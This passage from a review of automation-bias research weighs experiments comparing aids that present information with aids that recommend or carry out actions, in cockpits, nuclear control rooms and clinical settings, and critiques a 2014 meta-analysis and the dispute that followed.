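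Long experience with reliable automation could produce this result, because each uneventful flight gives a pilot another reason to treat silence from the automation as a sign that all is well. The life-support experiments found no such effect for commission errors, but they lasted only a couple of hours. Researchers cannot assign pilots different amounts of experience, and the experienced pilots may have differed in other ways, such as their age or the aircraft they had trained on, so the comparison does not establish that experience caused the omissions.

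Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, as in the similar experiment with students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tried to make some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on performance. This fits the suspicion that careful people tend to feel accountable anyway.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A few participants in the life-support task had made the same mistake.

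These false memories make it harder to tell why an error happened. Pilots asked whether they checked will tend to overstate how much they did. Interviews are also a poor way to distinguish the weak form of automation bias from the strong, because the difference depends on what the operator knew when deciding. Recordings of eye movements or control inputs would be better evidence.

Executing aids can also cause omissions by hiding evidence of a problem. Bragg and colleagues write that autopilots have contributed to many icing accidents and incidents by masking the effect of ice on the aircraft's control. As ice builds up, an autopilot holding altitude moves the controls to compensate. A pilot flying by hand would feel the aircraft becoming harder to fly, but one who is only monitoring may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

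Their computer simulations suggest that this can happen suddenly. In severe icing, an autopilot holding altitude could stall the aircraft or push the elevator to its limit, particularly at low speed. An attentive pilot may still be able to see the autopilot making unusual trim adjustments, but few pilots in the survey mentioned such signs. With the autopilot on, the pilot has to look for a small movement and know how to interpret it, instead of feeling something that is hard to ignore.

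### Letting the pilot or the computer fire

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared an aid that recommends an action with one that carries it out. Twelve pilots followed a flight path in a simulator while watching five lights and four gauges and dealing with targets on the ground. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon. With the first aid, the computer found and identified the target and selected the weapon, but the pilot had to check the choice and fire. With the second, the computer also fired, without asking for consent. The pilots also did the whole task unaided.

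Pilots took an average of 3.28 seconds to respond to a problem with the lights or gauges when they fired the weapon themselves, compared with 3.81 seconds when the computer fired it. The difference was significant, but the 95% confidence interval implied by Hancock's test result runs from almost zero to about one second. Neither average differed significantly from unaided performance.

The ranking was reversed for flight-path accuracy. According to Hancock, pilots followed the path most accurately when the computer fired, less accurately when they fired themselves and least accurately with no aid. Two of the averages he prints would mean that the aids made tracking worse, but he consistently writes that they improved it.

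Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control over the release of weapons. There may be good moral and legal reasons for this, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The half-second difference on the gauges has to be weighed against better control of the aircraft, and Hancock himself says this trade-off is hard to settle.

The instructions may also have slowed the pilots' responses. Pilots knew that after the trial in which the computer fired, they would have to report how many targets it had correctly destroyed, so they had to watch it and keep count. They did not have to do this when they fired the weapons themselves, so counting, rather than giving up control, could have caused the delay. Hancock acknowledges that the question tested memory as well as monitoring.

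The experiment provides surprisingly little evidence about errors caused by the aids. The computer selected the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets in each aided trial. When the computer also fired, only one pilot's answer failed to reflect the mistake. But the pilots were expecting the question, the mistake had just happened, and they had no way to prevent it. When the pilots controlled the trigger, each had only one chance to follow a wrong selection, and overall accuracy was so high that it did not differ from accuracy without an aid.

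Hancock had also expected pilots to feel more strain when the computer fired, because they would be responsible for an action they could not control. Their ratings of workload and mood showed no difference. The strain may not exist, but the aided trials lasted only six minutes, and the simulated weapon put nobody in danger.

### Procedures in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson tested automation in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. Licensed operators worked through complex scenarios. Nuclear operators rely heavily on procedures that specify what to do, and the experiment compared four levels of automating them.

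Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, summarise the results as rank correlations with the level of automation. The correlation was zero for both performance on the main task and operators' reported workload. For situation awareness, meaning how well operators understood what was happening in the plant, it was 1, the highest possible value. Their statistical analysis also found that automation had a large effect on situation awareness, accounting for about 30% of the variation that remained after allowing for other factors.

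The usual theory predicts that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload but makes operators less aware of the situation. The nuclear operators showed none of these effects. Jamieson and Skraaning see this as part of a pattern. They say such models have been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

The zero correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method for calculating them treats two levels of automation as tied unless the difference between them is statistically significant. An experiment with few participants can therefore produce a correlation of zero even if automation has a moderate effect. The increase in situation awareness does not have this problem, because it is a positive finding in the opposite direction from the prediction.

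One possible explanation is that automating the procedure gave the operators more time to watch the plant. Lorenz and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the better checking with their veto aid. If so, the result counts against the premise that people lose track of a situation when they no longer choose or carry out the response. An operator may learn more about a plant by watching it than by working through a long list of steps.

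But an operator who understands the plant's overall state can still approve a wrong automated step, especially if it looks routine. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary doesn't report how operators performed after the automation stopped, or how many omission or commission errors they made. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the icing study, in which the command display did extra harm when it was wrong. The experiment also varied only the automation of procedures, which mostly support the back end, so it cannot show whether a diagnostic aid would have been safer.

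### Realistic conditions and small groups

A realistic simulator can give participants evidence that a desktop task leaves out. In the icing study, the evidence against a wrong display was a physical sensation, which pilots might have found more convincing than a gauge or harder to interpret. Realistic settings also let researchers study whole crews. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether one crew member should communicate with an automated system or the exchange should be open to the whole crew. This could greatly affect errors, because crew members cannot question advice they never saw.

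Even good simulators differ from normal work in other ways. The icing displays were wrong 30% of the time, and Hancock's computer chose the wrong weapon for one target in six. Pilots would probably catch fewer of an aid's errors if it rarely failed, but they might also be more careful in a real aircraft, where a stall could kill them. Because these differences would have opposite effects on the stall rate, the 89% found in the simulator is not a sound estimate of what would happen in service.

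Making failures as rare as they are in service leaves too few errors to compare. Hancock kept targets infrequent for realism, and the pilots handled nearly all of them correctly. To observe more errors, an experimenter has to either make the aid fail more often, which teaches participants to distrust it, or recruit many more people who each see only one or two failures.

Professionals are hard to recruit and can vary widely in skill. Hancock's pilots had between just under 100 and 5,500 hours of flying experience, and only one had worked with fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer transmits the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. He compared each pilot with themselves, which removes some of this variation. The icing study compared different groups of pilots, so a few unusually trusting pilots in one group could have strongly affected the result.

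With nine pilots in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two displays only if the difference is at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation among pilots. This is about twice the smallest effect that the 18-person battlefield experiment could reliably detect. A significant difference between such small groups is likely to be an overestimate, because a smaller one would not have reached significance. Having each pilot fly more approaches would measure each pilot's behaviour more precisely but would not make the pilots more representative. Researchers would need about 64 pilots per display to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which could still matter for safety.

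## Pooled results and the dispute over them

Most experiments that compare front-end with back-end aids are small, so it is useful to pool their results. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They concluded that more automation helps while it works and does harm when it fails, and that the harm grows most when an aid starts choosing actions for the operator. There is much less evidence for the last point than there appears to be, and that evidence does not concern people who follow wrong advice.

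### Turning 18 experiments into ranks

A standard meta-analysis averages effect sizes across studies. Few of the 18 papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and then by an outcome such as accuracy or speed. Two conditions tied on the outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

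The next step was to calculate Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rank orders agree. It takes every possible pair of conditions and checks whether the more automated one also ranks higher on the outcome. If C pairs agree in this way, D pairs go the opposite way, and T of the N pairs tie on the outcome, then:

tau = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

Tau runs from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and the most automated one does significantly better than the other two, which do not differ significantly from each other. The more automated aid does better in two of the three pairs and the third pair is a tie, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or +.82. Tau would be the same however large the differences were, as long as they were significant. With only two conditions, any significant difference gives +1 or −1.

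Finally, Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus across experiments, weighting each experiment equally regardless of size, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance on the main task | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
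| Routine performance on side tasks | 8 | +.29 | .04 |
| Operators' ratings of workload | 12 | −.24 | .06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The benefit for routine performance is the most secure result. However, manual work counted as the lowest degree of automation, so part of the benefit may reflect only that people did better with an aid than without one. The other results are close to the usual threshold of .05. A test that allowed for effects in either direction would roughly double the p-values, and only the routine benefit would remain significant. Allowing for both directions matters most for situation awareness, because two of the 11 experiments found that it improved with more automation.

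The pooled results also leave one gap in the rank order. None of the 18 experiments compared strong support at an early stage, such as a suggested diagnosis, with weak support at a later one, such as a bare list of options, so the results cannot show which is riskier.

### What the critical boundary finding covers

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for factors that strengthened or weakened the trade-off. The participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the type of display made no clear difference. But in the six experiments that compared aids on either side of the step from information analysis to action selection, or from the front end to the back end, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. They called this step a critical boundary. Their explanation was that people remember what they produce themselves, so an operator who chooses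 the actions keeps a better grasp of the situation. They recommended that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

The published correlation of −.90 is attributed to six experiments, but the table of individual results contains return-to-manual figures for only two: −.82 for Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiment with the life-support system, and −1 for a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory. Their average is −.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding, so the other four experiments contributed nothing to it. These two experiments also account for much of the overall result. The average for the remaining seven experiments is −.17, which is not significantly different from zero.

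The −.82 also makes a modest finding look large. After removing the aids, Manzey and colleagues found only one decline in performance, a weak one in manual stabilising among users of the executing aid. If the −.82 reflects that decline, the decline arose between recommending and executing, one step later than the proposed boundary.

More importantly, return-to-manual performance is a poor guide to how people respond to wrong advice from an aid that still seems to be working. Someone who is well practiced at the manual task could still be easily misled by bad advice.

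Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors as measures of situation awareness, together with direct tests of what operators knew. They reasoned that someone who makes either error has not realised that the automation made a mistake. But an operator can also know of the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. Because the measures were combined, the average of −.29 cannot show whether commission errors, omission errors or something else got worse.

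Only three of the six boundary experiments have a figure for situation awareness, and two of those figures are zero. The third, −.71, is from Manzey and colleagues, who found no significant difference in commission errors between their three aids. The method gives −.71 when one of four conditions, at either end of the scale, differs from the other three. The figure could therefore reflect users of the executing aid checking less thoroughly, or merely the difference between having an aid and having none.

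The failure results omit the best evidence about wrong recommendations. In Crocoll and Coury's air-defence experiment, Rovira and colleagues' battlefield experiment and Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong back-end output did more harm than wrong front-end output. All three are among the six, but they have no entry for return-to-manual performance or situation awareness. The pooled analysis used only their results from when the aids worked. Those three experiments are better evidence than the critical boundary for the claim that recommendations produce more commission errors.

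### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the pooled experiments used students on simplified tasks. By their count, only four of the 18 used other participants, and one of those four gave military personnel work they were not trained for. The taus for routine performance in the four experiments are −.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average about +.05. The average for the other 12 experiments with a routine figure is +.66.

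The four experiments are weak evidence that professionals respond differently. One had six participants, and another had three at each level of automation. With so few people, a tau of zero means little. Only one of the four, with 20 air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance. In 2014 there seems to have been too little evidence about professionals to conclude that it contradicted the theory.

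Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-analysed four nuclear simulator studies to add to this evidence:

- In a 2009 study, the automation took the plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.
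- For a 1998 study, they tried to rank scenarios by how much automation each involved, using records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long. Depending on the formula, almost any ranking was possible.
- In the first of two 2002 experiments on automated procedures, automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. Most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, although the summary table describes them as licensed operators.
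- The second 2002 experiment is the one in which licensed operators' situation awareness improved with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning placed the two 2002 experiments alongside the earlier four but did not recalculate the overall averages. Adding them by the same method leaves the routine average at +.51 and moves the return-to-manual average only from −.34 to −.30. The average for situation awareness shrinks from −.29 to −.17 and is no longer significant. The claim that more automation makes people less aware is therefore fragile. The routine benefit and the return-to-manual result still hold, though the return-to-manual result still depends heavily on the Berlin pair.

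The 1998 study raises a more basic difficulty, since a ranking is of little use if people cannot agree on the ranks. Airlines have run into the same problem, and Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA report on several that wrote fixed levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations that do not fit on a single scale. This is a good argument against assigning one level to a whole cockpit. It is a weaker argument against distinguishing front-end from back-end outputs, because people can usually tell whether a message describes the situation or proposes an action.

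David Kaber, whose 2018 article started this part of the exchange, accepts that the results of individual experiments conflict and that existing models are imprecise. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber still wants to keep levels of automation because they are handy and designers have nothing better. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber calls for descriptions of how people respond to different levels, which could support more detailed frameworks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help if the underlying concepts are faulty, and they think researchers will never have the resources to collect all the data such frameworks need.

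Wickens replied to Kaber that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could meet some of these concerns. One simplification is to merge the four stages into two, which *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes as working out what is going on and deciding what to do. These are essentially the front end and the back end.

It is also unclear whether the findings apply to people with no training. Even the students in these experiments had usually learned and practised a specific task. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, points out that nearly a billion people now use generative AI without such preparation. Among them, Pak notes, the trade-off could persist, grow or change form.

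### Was the nuclear experiment a fair test?

The dispute intensified when Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, presented the second 2002 experiment as a test of the trade-off. They reported no effect on performance during failures and warned designers against applying results from simple tasks to complex ones. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

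The most important objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the experiment does not test what happens when the aid itself fails. The aid, a computerised procedure system, remained available and recommended no wrong steps. The fault was a relief valve in the plant that stuck open, and they argue that a highly automated aid for managing faults could easily help operators deal with a fault in the plant.

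This is mostly right, but the distinction is less clear in practice. The stuck valve prevented the conditions for the next step from being met, so the automated procedure could not continue. For the crew, that is a kind of automation failure, and probably a more realistic one than an aid that disappears for no reason. But an aid that stops is very different from one that gives a wrong instruction, so the experiment has some bearing on return-to-manual performance and almost none on commission errors.

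Another objection is to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings could also reflect what operators had worked out by the end of the scenario rather than what they knew when the fault appeared. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the 2014 analysis itself used a very broad definition of situation awareness. That is true, since it included omission and commission errors, but it doesn't show that either measure is a good test.

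Wickens and colleagues also think the operators' opinions deserved more weight. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty from being out of the loop, as the theory predicts. These effects were large, accounting for 41% and 20% of the relevant variation. The 30% reported for situation awareness came from a narrower test for a steady rise across the four levels. On the general test used for the two ratings, it works out at about 11%. Operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, so their ratings do not prove that they performed worse. Still, the evidence from this experiment is more mixed than its main result suggests.

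The remaining two objections are the small sample and the lack of a routine comparison. With eight crews, a comparison between two levels has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged in 2020 that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show performance rising in normal conditions and falling in failures. Yet in their 2018 tables they entered a zero for this experiment under routine performance and left the return-to-manual column blank, so the same null result appears to have been classified differently in the two publications.

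In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections and stood by their conclusions. They enlarged the small sample with data from two more test scenarios in the same series. The effects on response time and task performance were again far from significant (p = .78 and .70), and they put the power of the larger analysis at 94%. This makes a large effect unlikely but does not exclude a smaller one, because power always refers to an effect of a particular size. The extra data also cannot show the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the fault tested was a stuck valve.

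Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open, which seems right given the evidence on both sides. The two sides have also moved closer on what to study next. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have been unclear about which failures are suitable for testing these predictions. Fifteen commentaries followed, and none defended the usual practice of making an aid fail for no apparent reason. A pooled analysis that separated silent aids, wrong diagnoses, wrong recommendations and complete breakdowns would be far more useful than another that averaged all failures together.

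### Later experiments on wrong output

Some of the experiments that Wickens relies on do use wrong output. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which the 2014 analysis included before the paper was published, reports an experiment in which 36 people steered a simulated robotic arm. According to Wickens, one aid drew a line showing the correct path, and another was an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials without a failure, the system received the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. A separate warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot had given the best routine performance but did the most harm on this trial, while the line alone had improved routine performance and did little harm when it was wrong.

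*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* recommends a medium stage of automation based on such results. The experiment supports keeping a person in manual control, but it provides less evidence about front-end aids than Wickens suggests. Wickens treats the line as support for situation awareness, although a line that shows the path to follow is very close to a recommendation. If it is read as one, the experiment compared an aid that recommends an action with an aid that carries it out.

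Wickens also describes research by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and after a run of good advice it gave a recommendation that sent an aircraft towards a third one. Performance fell sharply at this first failure, but much less for the half of the participants who had a display of the aircraft's heights. The display also helped a little when the advice was good. So it may be possible to keep most of the benefit of recommendations while reducing the harm from wrong ones, as Rovira and colleagues' experiment with contextual information also suggested. Wickens acknowledges that the research did not test a failed front-end aid for comparison.

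### When a back-end aid is worth the risk

A designer choosing between aids needs to know how much each one helps when it is right, how much it hurts when it is wrong, and how often each happens. Even perfect rank correlations would not provide this. A tau of −.90 could go with a drop of two percentage points or of 60, and it doesn't measure how often the aid fails.

Take some invented numbers. With a front-end aid, operators make 85% of decisions correctly when the aid is right and 70% when it is wrong. With a back-end aid, the figures are 95% and 40%. The back-end aid therefore gains 10 percentage points when both aids are right and loses 30 when both are wrong. Call the gain G, the loss L and the share of occasions on which the aids are right r. The back-end aid gives more correct decisions overall when:

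r × G > (1 − r) × L

Solving for r gives the break-even reliability:

r = L / (G + L) = 0.30 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 75%

If both aids are right 90% of the time, operators make 89.5% of decisions correctly with the back-end aid and 83.5% with the front-end aid. If both are right only 60% of the time, they make 73% correctly with the back-end aid and 79% with the front-end aid.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. But the occasions on which an aid is wrong may also be the dangerous ones, such as an unusual fault that its designers did not foresee. If a mistake on those occasions costs k times as much as a mistake when the aid is right, the loss counts k times:

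r = kL / (G + kL)

With k = 10, the break-even point is 3 / 3.1, or about 97%. An aid that is right 90% of the time now falls well short of that, although it still produces more correct decisions. Two designers, one automating a warehouse and the other an aircraft, could therefore agree on every experimental result and still choose different aids.

The formula assumes a trade-off. But in Leidheiser's version of the battlefield task, people did slightly better with wrong recommendations than with a wrong list, so the recommending aid would have been the better choice at any level of reliability.

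A harder problem is that L may grow as the aid becomes more reliable and people check it less. Suppose a more reliable version of the back-end aid is right 97.5% of the time, which is above the 97% threshold, but its users now get only 20% of decisions right when it is wrong. If nothing changes for the front-end aid, L grows from 30 points to 50 and the threshold rises to about 98%, so the improved aid still falls short. A designer therefore has to measure accuracy under wrong advice at the reliability the aid will have in service, and cannot use the figure from an experiment in which the aid was wrong on every fifth trial.

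## Clinical studies of information and recommendations

Doctors use front-end aids, which may summarise a patient's condition, measure something in a tissue sample or warn of a dangerous prescription, and back-end aids, which recommend a treatment. In the icing experiment, a wrong command did more harm than a wrong status display, and Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays might be safer in medicine too. In a recent experiment with trauma doctors, however, information with a recommendation improved their decisions, while information alone had no detectable effect. Other clinical experiments have found that wrong front-end output can mislead specialists, and that people overlook problems a front-end aid fails to mark.

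### Treatment decisions for injured children

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two displays for doctors who treat badly injured children. The leader of a trauma team hears findings from the ambulance crew and from colleagues examining the child, and has to decide quickly whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The participants were 34 doctors and one nurse practitioner from six American health systems, 22 of them still in training. The analysis included 34 participants because one had trouble playing the videos.

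Each participant worked online through 12 cases adapted from real patients. A recorded voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to say whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery, both or neither. The researchers chose cases that a statistical model placed near the borderline for one of the two treatments. Two doctors reviewed the records to determine which children had needed blood. For brain surgery, the researchers treated the hospital's decision as correct, which is a weaker standard because the hospital could have been wrong.

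In three of the cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, they had the front-end aid, a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them, highlighted the abnormal ones and used colour to show changes in vital signs. In the other six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two treatments once the recording had ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and three of the 12 recommendations each participant received were wrong. They told participants that the system could make occasional mistakes, but not how often.

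Mastrianni and colleagues break accuracy down by when participants settled on their final answer. The odds ratios in the last column compare the odds of a correct decision with the odds without AI, adjusted for differences between cases and specialties.

| Support | Correct, if settled during the recording | Correct, if settled afterwards | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
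| No AI | 56% | 55% | – |
| Information | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Only the display with recommendations was significantly better than no AI. Neither display changed how long participants took to decide.

A direct comparison favoured the display with recommendations over the display with information alone, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 1.44, confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14). The results therefore don't establish that recommendations are better than information alone. The information display was also tested on fewer decisions (204 against 408), and the confidence interval for its effect is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one found for recommendations.

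### How much the recommendations contributed

The timing of the answers raises another doubt. The two displays worked in the same way until the recommendations appeared, which was only after the recording. Yet of the answers participants settled during the recording, 64% were right with one display and 55% with the other.

Part of this gap comes from how the answers are sorted. Answers that participants corrected after reading a recommendation are not counted among those settled during the recording, which raises the accuracy of the rest. But only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared, and counting them as wrong lowers the 64% to about 61%. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or a difference in the cases, or participants may have listened more carefully because they expected a verdict from the AI. The content of the recommendations can't explain it, because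 participants settled these answers before seeing them.

The second display also added a risk estimate, which is front-end information. While designing the displays, Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed doctors, some of whom said a risk level was hard to interpret without an explicit recommendation. The estimate may therefore not have helped much by itself, but the experiment did not test it separately.

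### When the recommendation was wrong

Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations (p = .47). In the icing experiment, by contrast, pilots stalled on 89% of approaches when their display was wrong. But the doctors' answers show that most of the wrong recommendations were unlikely to mislead anyone.

The recommendation was wrong in 102 decisions. In 31 of them, the participant had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In another 55, the participant had already answered when it appeared and did not change the answer, which was right 29 times and wrong 26 times. In one, the participant ran out of time. In the remaining 15, the participant gave or changed an answer after seeing the wrong recommendation, and eight of those answers agreed with it while seven went against it.

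There were at most eight clear commission errors, and some of those participants might have made the same mistake without the AI. The recommendation may also have done harm that is harder to see, by confirming the 26 answers that were already wrong and so giving participants a reason not to reconsider them.

The doctors mostly used the recommendation as a second opinion, while the pilots and the participants in the battlefield task had the aid's output before they chose. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with non-experts that suggest this order matters because people under time pressure tend to stay with whichever answer came first. In one, people who saw an AI's prediction at the start had more trouble moving away from a wrong prediction when they had less time. In the other, people decided first and were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had less time.

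A late recommendation protects people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice. After a correct recommendation appeared, participants kept a wrong answer in 51 of the trauma decisions and switched to the right one in 15. In a real emergency, the team may also already be preparing blood for a child who doesn't need it by the time the recommendation arrives. An earlier recommendation could prevent this, but the AI would have to make it with less information.

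### Choosing between information and recommendations

Unaided participants got more than four in ten of these decisions wrong. The cases were deliberately difficult, so this rate does not estimate how often trauma doctors make mistakes. Still, a designer who омits recommendations in order to prevent commission errors also has to count the mistakes that good recommendations would have corrected. If information alone does little to improve decisions, the front-end aid may be the more harmful choice even if no one ever makes an error by following it.

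However, the researchers introduced errors only into the recommendations, so the experiment did not compare wrong information with wrong recommendations. The results support showing information and recommendations together under these conditions, much as those of the military experiment with contextual information did. They do not show how doctors would have performed if the summary had left out a falling blood pressure.

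Doctors might be slow to notice such a fault. Of the 35 participants, 12 said they had ignored the recommendations, and many worried about relying on them too much. Few worried about the information display in the same way, and one surgical resident called it "pretty objective". Another participant pointed out that a summary can emphasise the wrong finding. If doctors trust front-end summaries more than recommendations, they may check the summaries less even when both are equally likely to be wrong.

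### Pathologists and a wrong measurement

The pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as an example of strong automation bias tested a front-end aid that was often wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts made the estimates alone, then repeated them two weeks later with an AI that gave its own percentage and marked the cells it had detected. The AI, a working program, was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

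The percentage of tumour cells matters because a sample with too few can give a false-negative result in a genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that proportion.

The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under a ten-second countdown, which applied to half of the images in each round. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. An earlier review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

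The 7% understates the chance that a wrong output will mislead an expert. The 560 estimates include those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, and neither could produce this error. A better denominator would include only the estimates where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Nobody repeated the estimates without the AI, and people rarely give the same estimate twice, especially two weeks apart. If the true figure is near 25%, a small random change can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Random changes may also explain some of the 29 switches from wrong to right.

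Time pressure did not change the number of reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread of errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

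There is better evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight. On a scale from 0, for keeping one's own estimate, to 1, for adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a significant difference. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, moving about halfway towards independent advice is often sensible, so these averages alone do not show that the experts trusted the AI too much.

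### Wrong diagnoses in other fields

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and others found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using a standard set of categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

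These figures look far worse than the 7% in the pathology experiment partly because they cover only the mammograms for which the AI was wrong, whereas the 7% covers all the aided estimates. Dratsch's radiologists also received ten correct suggestions first, which may have made them more trusting. In both experiments, experience helped but did not fully protect people from wrong front-end output.

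Accepting a computer's wrong diagnosis can lead to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of computer-read heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. The computer gave only a diagnosis, but doctors know the usual treatment for atrial fibrillation.

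Wrong output can also make people perform worse than they would with no aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. In the trauma experiment, however, participants did better than with no AI even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The stage of the decision therefore seems a poor guide to the harm unless we also know when the output appeared and whether people had already formed their own view.

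### Missing and false prescribing alerts

None of these studies gives a separate figure for problems that people missed because an aid gave no warning, but older work on rule-based prescribing alerts does. These alerts come from programs that check prescriptions against fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees entered prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. Students had no alerts for three of the patients and correct alerts for another three. For the remaining three, the system failed to flag the unsafe medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. Students could look up any medicine in a drug reference,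 which the researchers had told them to trust over the alerts.

| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Missing alerts increased omission errors by about 29 percentage points, and false alerts increased commission errors by about 57. These increases aren't directly comparable, because students without alerts already missed about half of the unsafe medicines, which left much less room for omission errors to rise. Assuming the system's mistakes never helped anyone, missing alerts misled about 56% of the students who would otherwise have caught the unsafe medicine, and false alerts misled about 61% of those who would otherwise have prescribed the safe one. On this measure, the two effects are similar.

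The results also imply that the alerts prevent more omissions than they cause if they catch more than about 41% of problems, assuming students behave the same way at every level of accuracy. In practice, students would probably rely more on a more accurate system, which would raise the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the harm from withholding safe medicines.

Both faults occurred in the same prescription list, so the omission rate is harder to interpret. A student who received a false alert may have concluded that the system was checking everything or had already found the only problem on the list. An aid that missed the unsafe medicine and gave no other alert might have caused fewer omissions.

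The alerts are also an imperfect example of a front-end aid, because they worked much like recommendations to withhold a medicine. The researchers had told students to handle any unsafe prescription by not prescribing the medicine. The omission errors are better evidence about front-end aids, since the system recommended nothing when it gave no alert.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) found that alerts led participants to check prescriptions less, and that participants who checked less made more errors when the alerts were wrong. This correlation does not prove that checking prevented errors, because the more careful participants may also have known more about the medicines.

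### Suggestions already filled in

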